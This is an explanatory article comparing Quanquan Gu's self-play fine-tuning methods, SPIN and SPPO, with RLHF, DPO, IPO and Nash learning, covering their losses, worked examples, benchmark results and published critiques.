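# Quanquan Gu's Self-Play Methods Compared with RLHF, DPO, IPO and Nash Learning

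## How do RLHF and DPO work, and what does SPIN change?

Quanquan Gu is an associate professor of computer science at UCLA and leads the UCLA Artificial General Intelligence Lab. In 2024 Gu's group published two methods for fine-tuning language models by self-play, in which a model learns in rounds from comparisons that include answers written by its earlier version. SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) needs only a set of example answers, while SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization) needs a judge that compares answers. Both take most of their mathematics from two older techniques, RLHF and DPO.

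### Examples, comparisons and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. After training the model on a very large body of text, developers usually adapt it by supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts x with good responses y and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. Training minimizes a loss, the average of −log p(y | x) over these examples. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the data, so supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the examples, which are expensive to collect.

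Comparisons are often cheaper. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, it is often easier to collect judgments about which of two responses is better than to collect expert demonstrations. To turn such judgments into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has one score r and the score difference fixes the chance that one response beats another:

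P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. (One score per response also leaves no room for circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.)

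RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually has three phases. Developers first do supervised fine-tuning. Then they sample pairs of responses from the resulting model, ask people to pick a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and fit a reward model, a network that outputs one score, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise

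average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is normally the model from the first phase. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy moves away from π_ref. KL is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

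This maximisation has an exact solution:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses to which the reference policy gives 0.5 each, with scores one point apart. With β = 1 the better one ends at 0.73, and with β = 0.5 it ends at 0.88, so a smaller β lets the scores pull harder. The trouble is that Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. Developers have therefore approached the solution by reinforcement learning, sampling from the model as they train it, in a procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe as complex and often unstable.

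Their alternative, DPO (direct preference optimization), gets rid of Z(x) by algebra. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z terms cancel. The chance that y_w beats y_l then depends on two log-ratios alone, and developers can fit the policy to the comparisons directly by minimising

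L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

DPO uses no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its loss, like SPIN's, depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Before training starts, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. The gap is then 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss would be the same if training instead halved the winner's probability and cut the loser's to an eighth, because the gap would still be 1.39.

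### One round of SPIN

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. More passes over the same examples no longer help the model, but its answers are still visibly worse than the examples, and SPIN uses that difference to improve it.

At the start of a round the current model, p_old, writes an answer y′ to each prompt in the fine-tuning set. The set already holds an answer y to the same prompt. SPIN counts y as the winner and y′ as the loser, without anybody comparing them, and training looks for a new model that separates the two:

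L_SPIN = ℓ( λ log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)) − λ log(p_new(y′ | x) / p_old(y′ | x)) )

The function ℓ can be any convex, decreasing function with a negative slope at zero. Chen and colleagues use the logistic loss, ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), which equals −log σ(t). At the end of the round, p_new replaces p_old and generates new answers.

Chen and colleagues derive this from a two-player game. One player is a scoring function f that should be high on the dataset's answers and low on generated ones. The other is a policy that should maximise the average f of its answers minus a KL penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from p_old. The policy's problem is the RLHF problem with f in place of the reward, so its solution is likewise p_old times exp(f/λ), rescaled to add up to one. They then allow only scoring functions of the form λ log(p_new/p_old). With this restriction, the same network gives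 both the best scoring function and the best policy against it, so a single minimisation finds both.

SPIN's central theorem describes when training stops. If p_old already matches the data distribution p_data, no other model has a lower loss, whatever λ is. Both answers in a pair then come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely in either order, and because ℓ is convex, lowering the loss on one order raises it at least as much on the other. If p_old does not match p_data, there is a λ for which some other model has a lower loss. Training therefore stops only at the data distribution, provided that the network can represent that distribution exactly and λ is suitable. The theorem shows only that a suitable λ exists (the proof finds small ones), not that the λ in use is suitable.

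For the logistic loss a second theorem gives the exact result of a round, again provided that the network can represent it:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · (p_data(y | x) / p_old(y | x))^(1/λ)

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The old model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8, while in the data A has 0.6 and B 0.4. With λ = 2, A's weight is 0.2 × √3 ≈ 0.346 and B's is 0.8 × √0.5 ≈ 0.566, so A's new probability is about 0.38. The next two rounds raise it to 0.49 and then 0.55. With λ = 1, it reaches 0.6 in the first round.

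When λ is below 1, the update overshoots. With λ = 0.5, A jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, returns to 0.2 in the next round, and keeps alternating forever. The formula converges to the data only when λ is above 0.5, although Chen and colleagues say it confirms that SPIN naturally converges. In their experiments, they set λ to 0.1 for the first three of four rounds. Their runs presumably avoided the swings because two passes over the data at a low learning rate stop far short of the exact minimum. If so, the formula describes an idealised SPIN rather than the one they ran.

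SPIN learns to imitate a dataset, not to find the answers people like best, even though it is described as a game. Suppose that every reader prefers A to B, but the dataset gives B 40 per cent of the time. A Nash policy, meaning a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, would always answer A. At its resting point, SPIN would still answer B 40 per cent of the time. The group first set out to find a Nash policy with SPPO.

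### How different is it from DPO?

Chen and colleagues call SPIN "fundamentally different" from DPO for three reasons. First, SPIN naturally proceeds in rounds, while DPO fits a policy to a fixed set of comparisons in one go. Second, SPIN needs only example answers rather than the winner and loser that DPO needs for every prompt, so it can be used between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Third, SPIN allows a free choice of loss and resembles DPO only when that loss is logistic.

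However, Chen and colleagues trained with the logistic loss. With that choice, replacing y with y_w, y′ with y_l, p_old with π_ref and λ with β turns the SPIN loss into the DPO loss. Training in rounds is not unique to SPIN either, since Chen and colleagues mention work from 2023 that had already generalised DPO to an iterative form. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that also has Gu as its last author, describes SPIN as a procedure that labels the policy's own responses as losers and the human ones as winners, then applies DPO to these synthetic pairs in each round.

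SPIN differs from RLHF and DPO in its preference data. It needs no preference annotation because it always labels the dataset's answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. The labels therefore show where an answer came from, not how good it is, so when the model writes a better answer than the dataset's, SPIN still trains against it.

### What the experiments found

Three benchmarks recur in the group's papers. The version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used here averages scores on six tests covering science questions, common sense, academic knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's answers in short conversations from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0, which matters for SPPO, measures how often a GPT-4-based judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

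Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a seven-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had made by supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. They drew 50,000 prompts from that set and ran four rounds, numbered 0 to 3. Round 0 used 50,000 pairs, and each later round used 100,000, half of them reused from the previous round. They compared the results with a DPO model trained from the same starting point on about 62,000 pairs of answers rated by GPT-4.

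| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8k (mathematics) | TruthfulQA | MMLU (knowledge) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| One more pass of supervised fine-tuning | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | – |
| SPIN, round 0 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
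| SPIN, round 3 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |
| DPO | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | – |
| SPIN, round 3, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 | – |

SPIN overtakes DPO on the leaderboard in round 1, but the MT-Bench table has no score for the DPO model. More training on familiar examples cannot explain SPIN's gain by itself, because another pass of supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. Mathematics and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the gain, while the MMLU score fell by almost a point. Applying DPO after the last SPIN round added another 0.89 points, so the GPT-4 ratings evidently contained some information that SPIN's automatic labels lack.

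SPIN needs no labels beyond the fine-tuning set. Chen and colleagues also make a broader claim, that it lets a model improve without feedback from humans or stronger models, and they call the dataset's answers human. But by their own description, OpenAI's Turbo models generated the UltraChat dialogues, so every winning answer in these experiments came from a commercial chatbot. OpenAI's models supplied the answers to imitate, though they did not judge which answers were better.

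One of the paper's examples shows this imitation. Asked how commuters in Southampton mostly travel, the starting model gave exact percentages, which the authors suspect it invented. The dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer about having no access to current data, and after one round the new model's answer does too. But the imitation may be shallow. Asked about the economic growth of Horsham, the round-2 model opened with the same kind of disclaimer and then quoted growth rates to a decimal place, although the dataset's answer gave no figures.

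Chen and colleagues also concede that imitating a fixed target distribution limits how good the model can become. They take the shrinking gains per round (2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points) as a sign that the model had reached a limit. That may be right, but they cut the learning rate to a fifth from round 2 onwards and raised the coefficient from 0.1 to 5.0 in round 3, and either change alone would slow the model's learning.

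### Instability

Other groups have had less success with the later rounds. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that SPIN is inherently unstable. When a generated answer is identical to the dataset's answer, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss equals log 2 whatever the network's parameters, so training has no direction. This is correct for a single pair of identical answers, but it overstates the problem when the model's distribution matches the data's, because two separate draws from the same distribution usually differ. Since the logistic loss is strictly convex, any departure from the data distribution then raises the average loss, and the training signal weakens near the match without vanishing.

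Wang and colleagues' measurements are stronger evidence than their argument. They trained Mistral-7B with SPIN for five rounds on 50,000 UltraChat examples and evaluated it on ten tests. The average score started at 48.42 and was 48.51, 47.82, 49.33, 48.61 and 48.57 after the five rounds, while the mathematics score varied between 32.85 and 40.26. With SPACE, their own method, the average rose in every round and reached 52.43. These figures do not refute Chen and colleagues' original result, because they come from the developers of a rival method and because the starting model, unlike Chen and colleagues', had not been through supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat. Still, Wang and colleagues cite two earlier groups that had also observed unstable convergence in SPIN.

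SPACE replaces the gap with a separate term for each answer. With equal numbers of real and generated answers, its loss is −log σ(log-ratio of y) − log σ(−log-ratio of y′), which starts at 1.39. If training doubles the probability of the dataset's answer and halves that of the generated one, the loss falls to 0.81. If training instead halves the first probability and cuts the second to an eighth, the loss falls only to 1.22. SPIN's loss is the same in both cases. In SPIN's first round, Wang and colleagues saw the log-ratio of the dataset's answers fall, and the gap widened only because the log-ratio of the generated answers fell faster, whereas under SPACE the log-ratio of the dataset's answers rose.

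In another paper, *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, the same team (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that over several rounds of SPIN the dataset's answers became less probable than the generated ones, even though their log-ratios were higher. This is possible because a log-ratio measures change since the previous round. An answer whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 has a higher log-ratio than one that stays at 0.3, but the model is still far more likely to produce the second. SPIN is meant to make the dataset's answers likely, so this finding is a more serious problem for it than a lost point on a benchmark. To fix the problem, the team drops the reference policy and adds a third answer, written by the initial model, to each comparison.

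## Why can a Bradley-Terry reward model not represent circular preferences, and does it matter?

Wu and colleagues argue that one score per answer cannot capture human preferences, so they designed SPPO to work without a reward model. Reward models and DPO both assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Wu and colleagues say that real preferences can form loops, and cite the psychologist Amos Tversky, who observed in 1969 that people weigh different factors and choose inconsistently. They also cite *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, for evidence that a model that reads two responses together predicts preferences more accurately than a Bradley-Terry reward model does. Loops may not explain this second finding, since a model that sees both responses can compare them detail by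 detail.

In the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B more than half the time exactly when r(A) > r(B). A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A would therefore need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. This argument doesn't depend on the logistic function, so it applies to every method that ranks responses by a single score. Conversely, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no ties and no cycles, some set of scores ranks the responses in agreement with every majority preference.

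Besides ruling out cycles, Bradley-Terry requires log-odds to add up along a chain, because the log-odds of A beating B, log(p/(1 − p)), must equal r(A) − r(B). If A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7, each step contributes 0.847, and the total of 1.695 means A must beat C with probability 0.845. If the true probability is 0.75, the preferences contain no cycle, but no Bradley-Terry model fits them. Wu and colleagues note that the scores PairRM, the small model that judges answers in their experiments, gives to pairs of responses need not add up. This departs from Bradley-Terry, but it does not show that PairRM's judgments are ever circular.

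### The preference game

If preferences can be circular, "the best answer" may not exist, and a method needs some other target. Munos and colleagues define one through a game between two policies. Write P(π beats π′) for the chance that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π′. The first player chooses π to make this chance high and the second chooses π′ to make it low, so the first player's best choice is

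π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee a win probability above one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some policy guarantees at least one half against every opponent. This is the Nash policy, which Wu and colleagues also call the von Neumann winner. It may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Munos and colleagues illustrate circular preferences with three kinds of people. In one version, the first kind ranks the three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. If the groups are equal in size, two thirds of the population prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The population's preferences are therefore circular even though each person's are consistent.

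In another version, Munos and colleagues make the groups slightly unequal, which breaks the tie between the answers. If the three groups with the rankings above make up 35, 30 and 35 per cent of the population, 70 per cent prefer A to B, 65 per cent prefer B to C and 65 per cent prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives scores of about 0.07 for A, 0 for C and −0.07 for B. A policy that maximises the score alone always answers A, although 65 per cent of people prefer C. The Nash policy answers A 30 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 40 per cent. Against this mixture, A wins 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.5 of the time, and B and C also win half the time.

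A small shift in preferences can change the score maximiser much more than the Nash policy. If five per cent of the population move from the third group to the second, the score maximiser switches completely from A to B, while no probability in the Nash policy changes by more than ten percentage points. The scores also depend on which answers developers compare. If they leave out B, C scores higher than A. Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence arises whenever Bradley-Terry does not fit the preferences exactly.

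They conclude that the Nash policy suits a diverse population better. The example supports this less firmly than it seems to. In practice, RLHF includes a KL penalty, which strongly affects the result when scores are this close. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer a probability of one third, RLHF ends at 56 per cent A, 29 per cent C and 15 per cent B, so it also mixes answers, though in different proportions from the Nash policy. Whether the Nash mixture is better also depends on how one scores the answers. If each person gives two points to their favourite answer and one to their second choice, always answering A scores 1.05 points on average, against 1.00 for the Nash policy.

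Even where Bradley-Terry holds exactly, the policy with the highest average score can lose to another policy more than half the time. Munos and colleagues take three answers with scores 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69), and allow only policies that give the first answer twice the probability of the second. The highest average score, 0.73, comes from mixing the first two answers two to one. But always giving the third answer beats that mixture 50 times in 99. A very high-scoring answer can raise the average score a lot, but its chance of winning a comparison can't exceed 100%. A strong KL penalty can restrict policies similarly, so a method that maximises win rate may have a different optimum from RLHF even in a population with no circular preferences.

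### How common are cycles?

Tversky's claim is about individuals, and it is contested. Munos and colleagues treat the question as open, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites several studies in which human choices were transitive under models that allow for random variation. Developers usually fit a reward model to judgments from many people, and, as the three groups show, a group can have circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. The case against reward models therefore doesn't depend on Tversky's claim, but it does require some evidence that populations have circular preferences about the answers language models give.

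Three answers can be ranked in six ways. When Liu and colleagues chose the share of people holding each ranking at random, about 6 per cent of the resulting populations had circular preferences. Real opinions are not random draws, so this figure is at most a rough guide to how often circular preferences occur in practice.

Liu and colleagues' main theorem sounds much stronger. It assumes that at least three labellers each rank the responses using a Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. A labeller picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those left in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability that the labellers' majority votes contain a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues infer that, with high probability, reward models will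 fail to capture human preferences.

That inference goes too far. Under a Luce model, a randomly chosen person prefers response i to response j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with log w as the score. The preferences of the population in the theorem therefore contain no cycles. Cycles appear only because a limited panel of labellers votes on a great many responses, some of them nearly tied. For any fixed set of responses with unequal weights, they would disappear as the panel grew. A reward model fitted to enough of these votes would recover the population's preferences. The theorem also counts any single cycle, even a harmless one. In one of Liu and colleagues' own examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent of the votes, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth.

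Direct measurements exist mainly for AI judges, which matter here because SPPO takes its preferences from one. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of prompts, most often when the three competing models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 20.9 to 22.9 per cent, not far from the 25 per cent expected of a judge that tossed a coin for each pair. For long explanatory answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports intransitivity rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 for Llama-4 and 15.3 for Gemini-2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that intransitivity is common, varies with model and task, and is worse in weaker judges. All of these judges are older models, so current ones may well be more consistent.

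The evidence suggests that the cycles are probably mistakes rather than structure that a training method ought to respect. Xu and colleagues trace much of the problem to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it was shown first or second. When they showed each pair in both orders and averaged over all prompts, they found no cycle among the 20 models they compared. To make the rankings more stable, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to a tournament in which every model meets every other. This raised the rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

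Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were circular. But eight summaries make 56 triples, so between a third and two thirds of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. Gupta and Kumar then removed the cycles by reversing as few judgments as possible. Overall, this did not bring the rankings closer to human ones, and Gupta and Kumar describe the cycles as sparse noise. If that is right, a scalar reward loses little by smoothing the cycles away, and a method that fits every judgment would be learning the judge's errors.

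### Does a Nash policy serve people better?

Even if cycles are rare, the Nash policy might be a better target for a population that disagrees. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give the best argument for this in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They suppose that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The parameter b sets how closely choices follow utilities. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility the method reaches, in the worst possible population.

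Nash learning has a distortion of about b/2, and no method that uses one comparison per person can do better. With b = 10, the Nash policy is guaranteed roughly a fifth of the best possible average. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about b when nothing limits how far the policy may move. With a KL limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in b, or be unbounded if developers choose the pairs to compare in a correlated way.

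*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, shows that the exponential loss arises because the responses people compared came from a different distribution than the reference policy's. Without this mismatch, RLHF with clipped rewards has a distortion proportional to b, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Self-play methods remove most of the mismatch by comparing responses from the current policy, so using a reward model in that setting may be worse by only a constant factor in the worst case.

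Nash policies protect minorities less than the three-group example suggests. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the payoff is a function of the preference probability. For a wide class of payoffs, including the probability itself, the solution always gives the response that a majority prefers to each alternative, if one exists. So if 51 per cent prefer A to every alternative, the Nash policy always answers A, whatever the other 49 per cent prefer. It mixes responses only when majority preferences are circular, and then it draws them from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth, learnable payoff can guarantee a unique solution that matches a chosen target, such as giving each answer in proportion to its support, even when Bradley-Terry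 holds.

### The group's own test

Gu's group tested the matter directly with a new kind of judge. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they replace the single score with a list of numbers, an embedding, in their General Preference embedding Model (GPM). In the simplest case each response i has two numbers, (aᵢ, bᵢ), and the log-odds that i beats j are

s(i beats j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

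Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities always add up to one. If every response has the same second number c, the formula becomes c(aᵢ − aⱼ), which is Bradley-Terry. Three responses form a cycle if they are placed 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius one. The score between neighbours is then the sine of 120 degrees, 0.866, so each response beats the next with probability 0.70. Larger embeddings add up the scores from several such pairs of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough pairs the model can represent any pattern of preferences. GPM also needs little computation, because it compares K responses by processing each one once, as a reward model does, whereas a judge that reads responses in pairs needs a number of runs that grows with K².

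The first experiment used cycles that Zhang and colleagues constructed from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In one of the four sets, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness and helpfulness beats honesty. GPM predicted 100 per cent of the comparisons correctly in every set, while the Bradley-Terry model scored 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues overstate the failure when they write that any such model "behaves like a random guess". A strict ranking can get two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the ceiling for a scalar model is 66.7 per cent if all pairs are equally frequent, and three of the four results come close to it. The experiment confirms that GPM can learn cycles, but it can't show how common they are in preference data because the researchers constructed them.

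On RewardBench, which tests judges on chat, safety and reasoning, GPM's best average with a two-billion-parameter base model was 82.29, which is 7.44 points above Bradley-Terry's 74.85. With eight billion parameters, the gain shrank to 1.34 points, from 90.56 to 91.90. Both GPM averages are the best of four embedding sizes, chosen by their scores on RewardBench itself. Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from the chat categories, while its safety and reasoning scores fell slightly. Circular preferences cannot explain these gains directly, because each RewardBench item pairs one good response with one bad one, and a scalar score could in principle get every item right. The extra numbers in GPM's embeddings probably make the judge easier to train or more flexible in some other way.

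In the test closest to practice, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with each judge. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran three rounds of SPPO, which makes an answer more probable the more often it beats the policy's other answers. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with answer length as a percentage of the starting model's.

| Judge | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length |
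|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.34 | 23.07 | 100 |
| Bradley-Terry, 2B | 42.12 | 40.01 | 109 |
| GPM, 2B | 45.61 | 36.06 | 128 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 40.92 | 42.55 | 99 |
| GPM, 8B | 41.64 | 39.45 | 122 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the raw win rate, on which GPM is ahead for both sizes. On the length-controlled rate, GPM is behind by four points with the small judges and three with the large ones. They repeated the comparison with a variant of SPPO that uses the log-odds instead of the win probability. Across both versions and all rounds, GPM has the higher raw win rate in all twelve comparisons but the higher length-controlled rate in only two. Answers grew most with the log-odds variant and the 8B GPM judge, reaching 166 per cent of their original length by the third round. The simplest explanation is that training with GPM made the policy's answers longer, and that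 AlpacaEval's judge favoured them for their length.

AlpacaEval is a poor test of a Nash policy's benefits because it measures wins against a single opponent, while a Nash policy is meant to hold up against every opponent. A fair test would compare the trained policies with many opponents, using judges or groups of people whose preferences are known to be circular. Until someone runs such a test, the practical case for abandoning Bradley-Terry because of cycles is weak. SPPO hardly depends on that case, since it raised the length-controlled win rate from 23 to over 40 per cent with a plain Bradley-Terry judge.

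## How does SPPO differ from DPO and IPO?

SPPO adapts multiplicative weights, an algorithm for repeated games in which a player makes each move more probable the better it does. Wu and colleagues follow a 1999 version by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. In SPPO the moves are responses and the opponent is the current policy, π_t. Each round aims at a new policy:

π_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t | x)) / Z(x)

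P(y beats π_t | x) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from the current policy, η sets the size of the step, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities, as in RLHF. Taking logarithms gives the log-ratio that each response should have after the round:

log(π_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) = η · P(y beats π_t | x) − log Z(x)

DPO cancels the costly Z(x) by comparing two responses. Wu and colleagues instead replace log Z(x) with the constant η/2 and fit each response separately, by minimising a squared error:

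L_SPPO = ( log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − η · (P(y beats π_t | x) − 1/2) )²

A response that wins half its comparisons should therefore keep its probability. With η = 1, a response that wins 90 per cent should become e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 times as likely.

The ideal update has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the win rate as the reward, 1/η as β and the current policy as the reference policy. Within a round, each response has a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular. Circular preferences matter only because the scores change between rounds. In the earlier population of three unequal groups, A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If the three responses start with equal probabilities, A has a win rate of 0.517, C 0.500 and B 0.483. With η = 10, the update gives A a probability of 39 per cent, C 33 and B 28. Against this new policy, C has a win rate of 0.517 and A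 only 0.506, so C gains most in the next round. With a fixed Bradley-Terry reward, A would gain most in every round.

### One round as run

Wu and colleagues started from two models already tuned for conversation, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and ran three rounds on each. They used the prompts in UltraFeedback but none of its responses. A round went as follows:

1. They took a fresh third of the prompts, about 20,000.
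2. The current policy wrote five responses to each prompt.
3. PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, estimated the probability that each response beats each of the others.
4. They averaged these probabilities for each response, counting its comparison with itself as 0.5, to estimate its win rate against the policy.
5. They kept the responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores and discarded the other three.
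6. They trained the policy on the two remaining responses with the SPPO loss, and the result became the next round's π_t.

A response that is certain to beat the other four has an estimated win rate of 4.5/5 = 0.9. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the two kept responses instead of all five samples, Mistral's final length-controlled win rate was only slightly lower, at 28.26 per cent instead of 28.53.

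### IPO already does without Bradley-Terry

Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed IPO (identity preference optimisation) to fix a weakness in DPO (*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, 2024). When one answer beats another in every comparison in the dataset, Bradley-Terry can match the 100 per cent win rate only with an infinite difference in scores, so DPO drives the losing answer's probability towards zero however large β is. This is likely with small samples, because an answer that people prefer 80 per cent of the time may well have won the only comparison collected. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected in practice, because a regularised reward model never reaches infinite scores.

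IPO maximises the win rate itself, against a fixed policy μ:

P(π beats μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A win rate cannot exceed one, so the KL penalty keeps its force. If two answers start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.62 with τ = 1 and 0.99 with τ = 0.1, while DPO gives it 1 in both cases. Because any preference function yields a win rate, IPO needs no Bradley-Terry assumption. Its loss, like DPO's, uses pairs:

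L_IPO = ( log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l − 1/(2τ) )²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, but IPO's loss is lowest at a finite gap. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a few abstract actions, so their results don't show how well it trains a language model.

The policy that maximises IPO's objective is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y beats μ | x)/τ). This is exactly SPPO's ideal update if the current policy serves as both μ and π_ref, and τ = 1/η. The case against Bradley-Terry is therefore no reason to choose SPPO over IPO. Wu and colleagues object instead to IPO's pairwise loss. They accept that IPO, repeated in rounds, can reach the Nash policy, a guarantee they say DPO lacks.

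### One gap or two targets

To compare the losses, Wu and colleagues write a for the winner's log-ratio divided by η and b for the loser's. They assume that the winner is certain to win and rescale IPO's target gap to 1. The losses become

DPO: −log σ(a − b)  IPO: (a − b − 1)²  SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

DPO and IPO depend only on the gap a − b, while SPPO has a separate target for each response. Two outcomes with the same gap show the difference:

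| Outcome | a | b | DPO loss | IPO loss | SPPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner gains, loser falls | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| Both fall | −1 | −2 | 0.313 | 0 | 4.5 |

With η = 1, the first outcome multiplies the winner's probability by 1.65 and the loser's by 0.61. The second multiplies them by 0.37 and 0.14. IPO's loss is at its minimum in both cases. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, a 2023 paper, had already pointed out that IPO controls the ratio of two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves.

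Wu and colleagues consider this important because Pal and colleagues (2024) observed that DPO lowers the loser's probability but barely changes the winner's. Later work finds that the winner often loses probability too, an effect called likelihood displacement. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. In the worst case for Llama-3-8B, the probability of the preferred answer, "Yes", fell from 0.99 to 0.03. They found similar falls with IPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows that displacement also occurs on test prompts.

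Training can lower the probability of the preferred response, which does no harm if the probability moves to an equally good answer. But when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. This displacement was worst when the model represented the two responses in a pair similarly, and removing such pairs from the training data largely prevented the harm.

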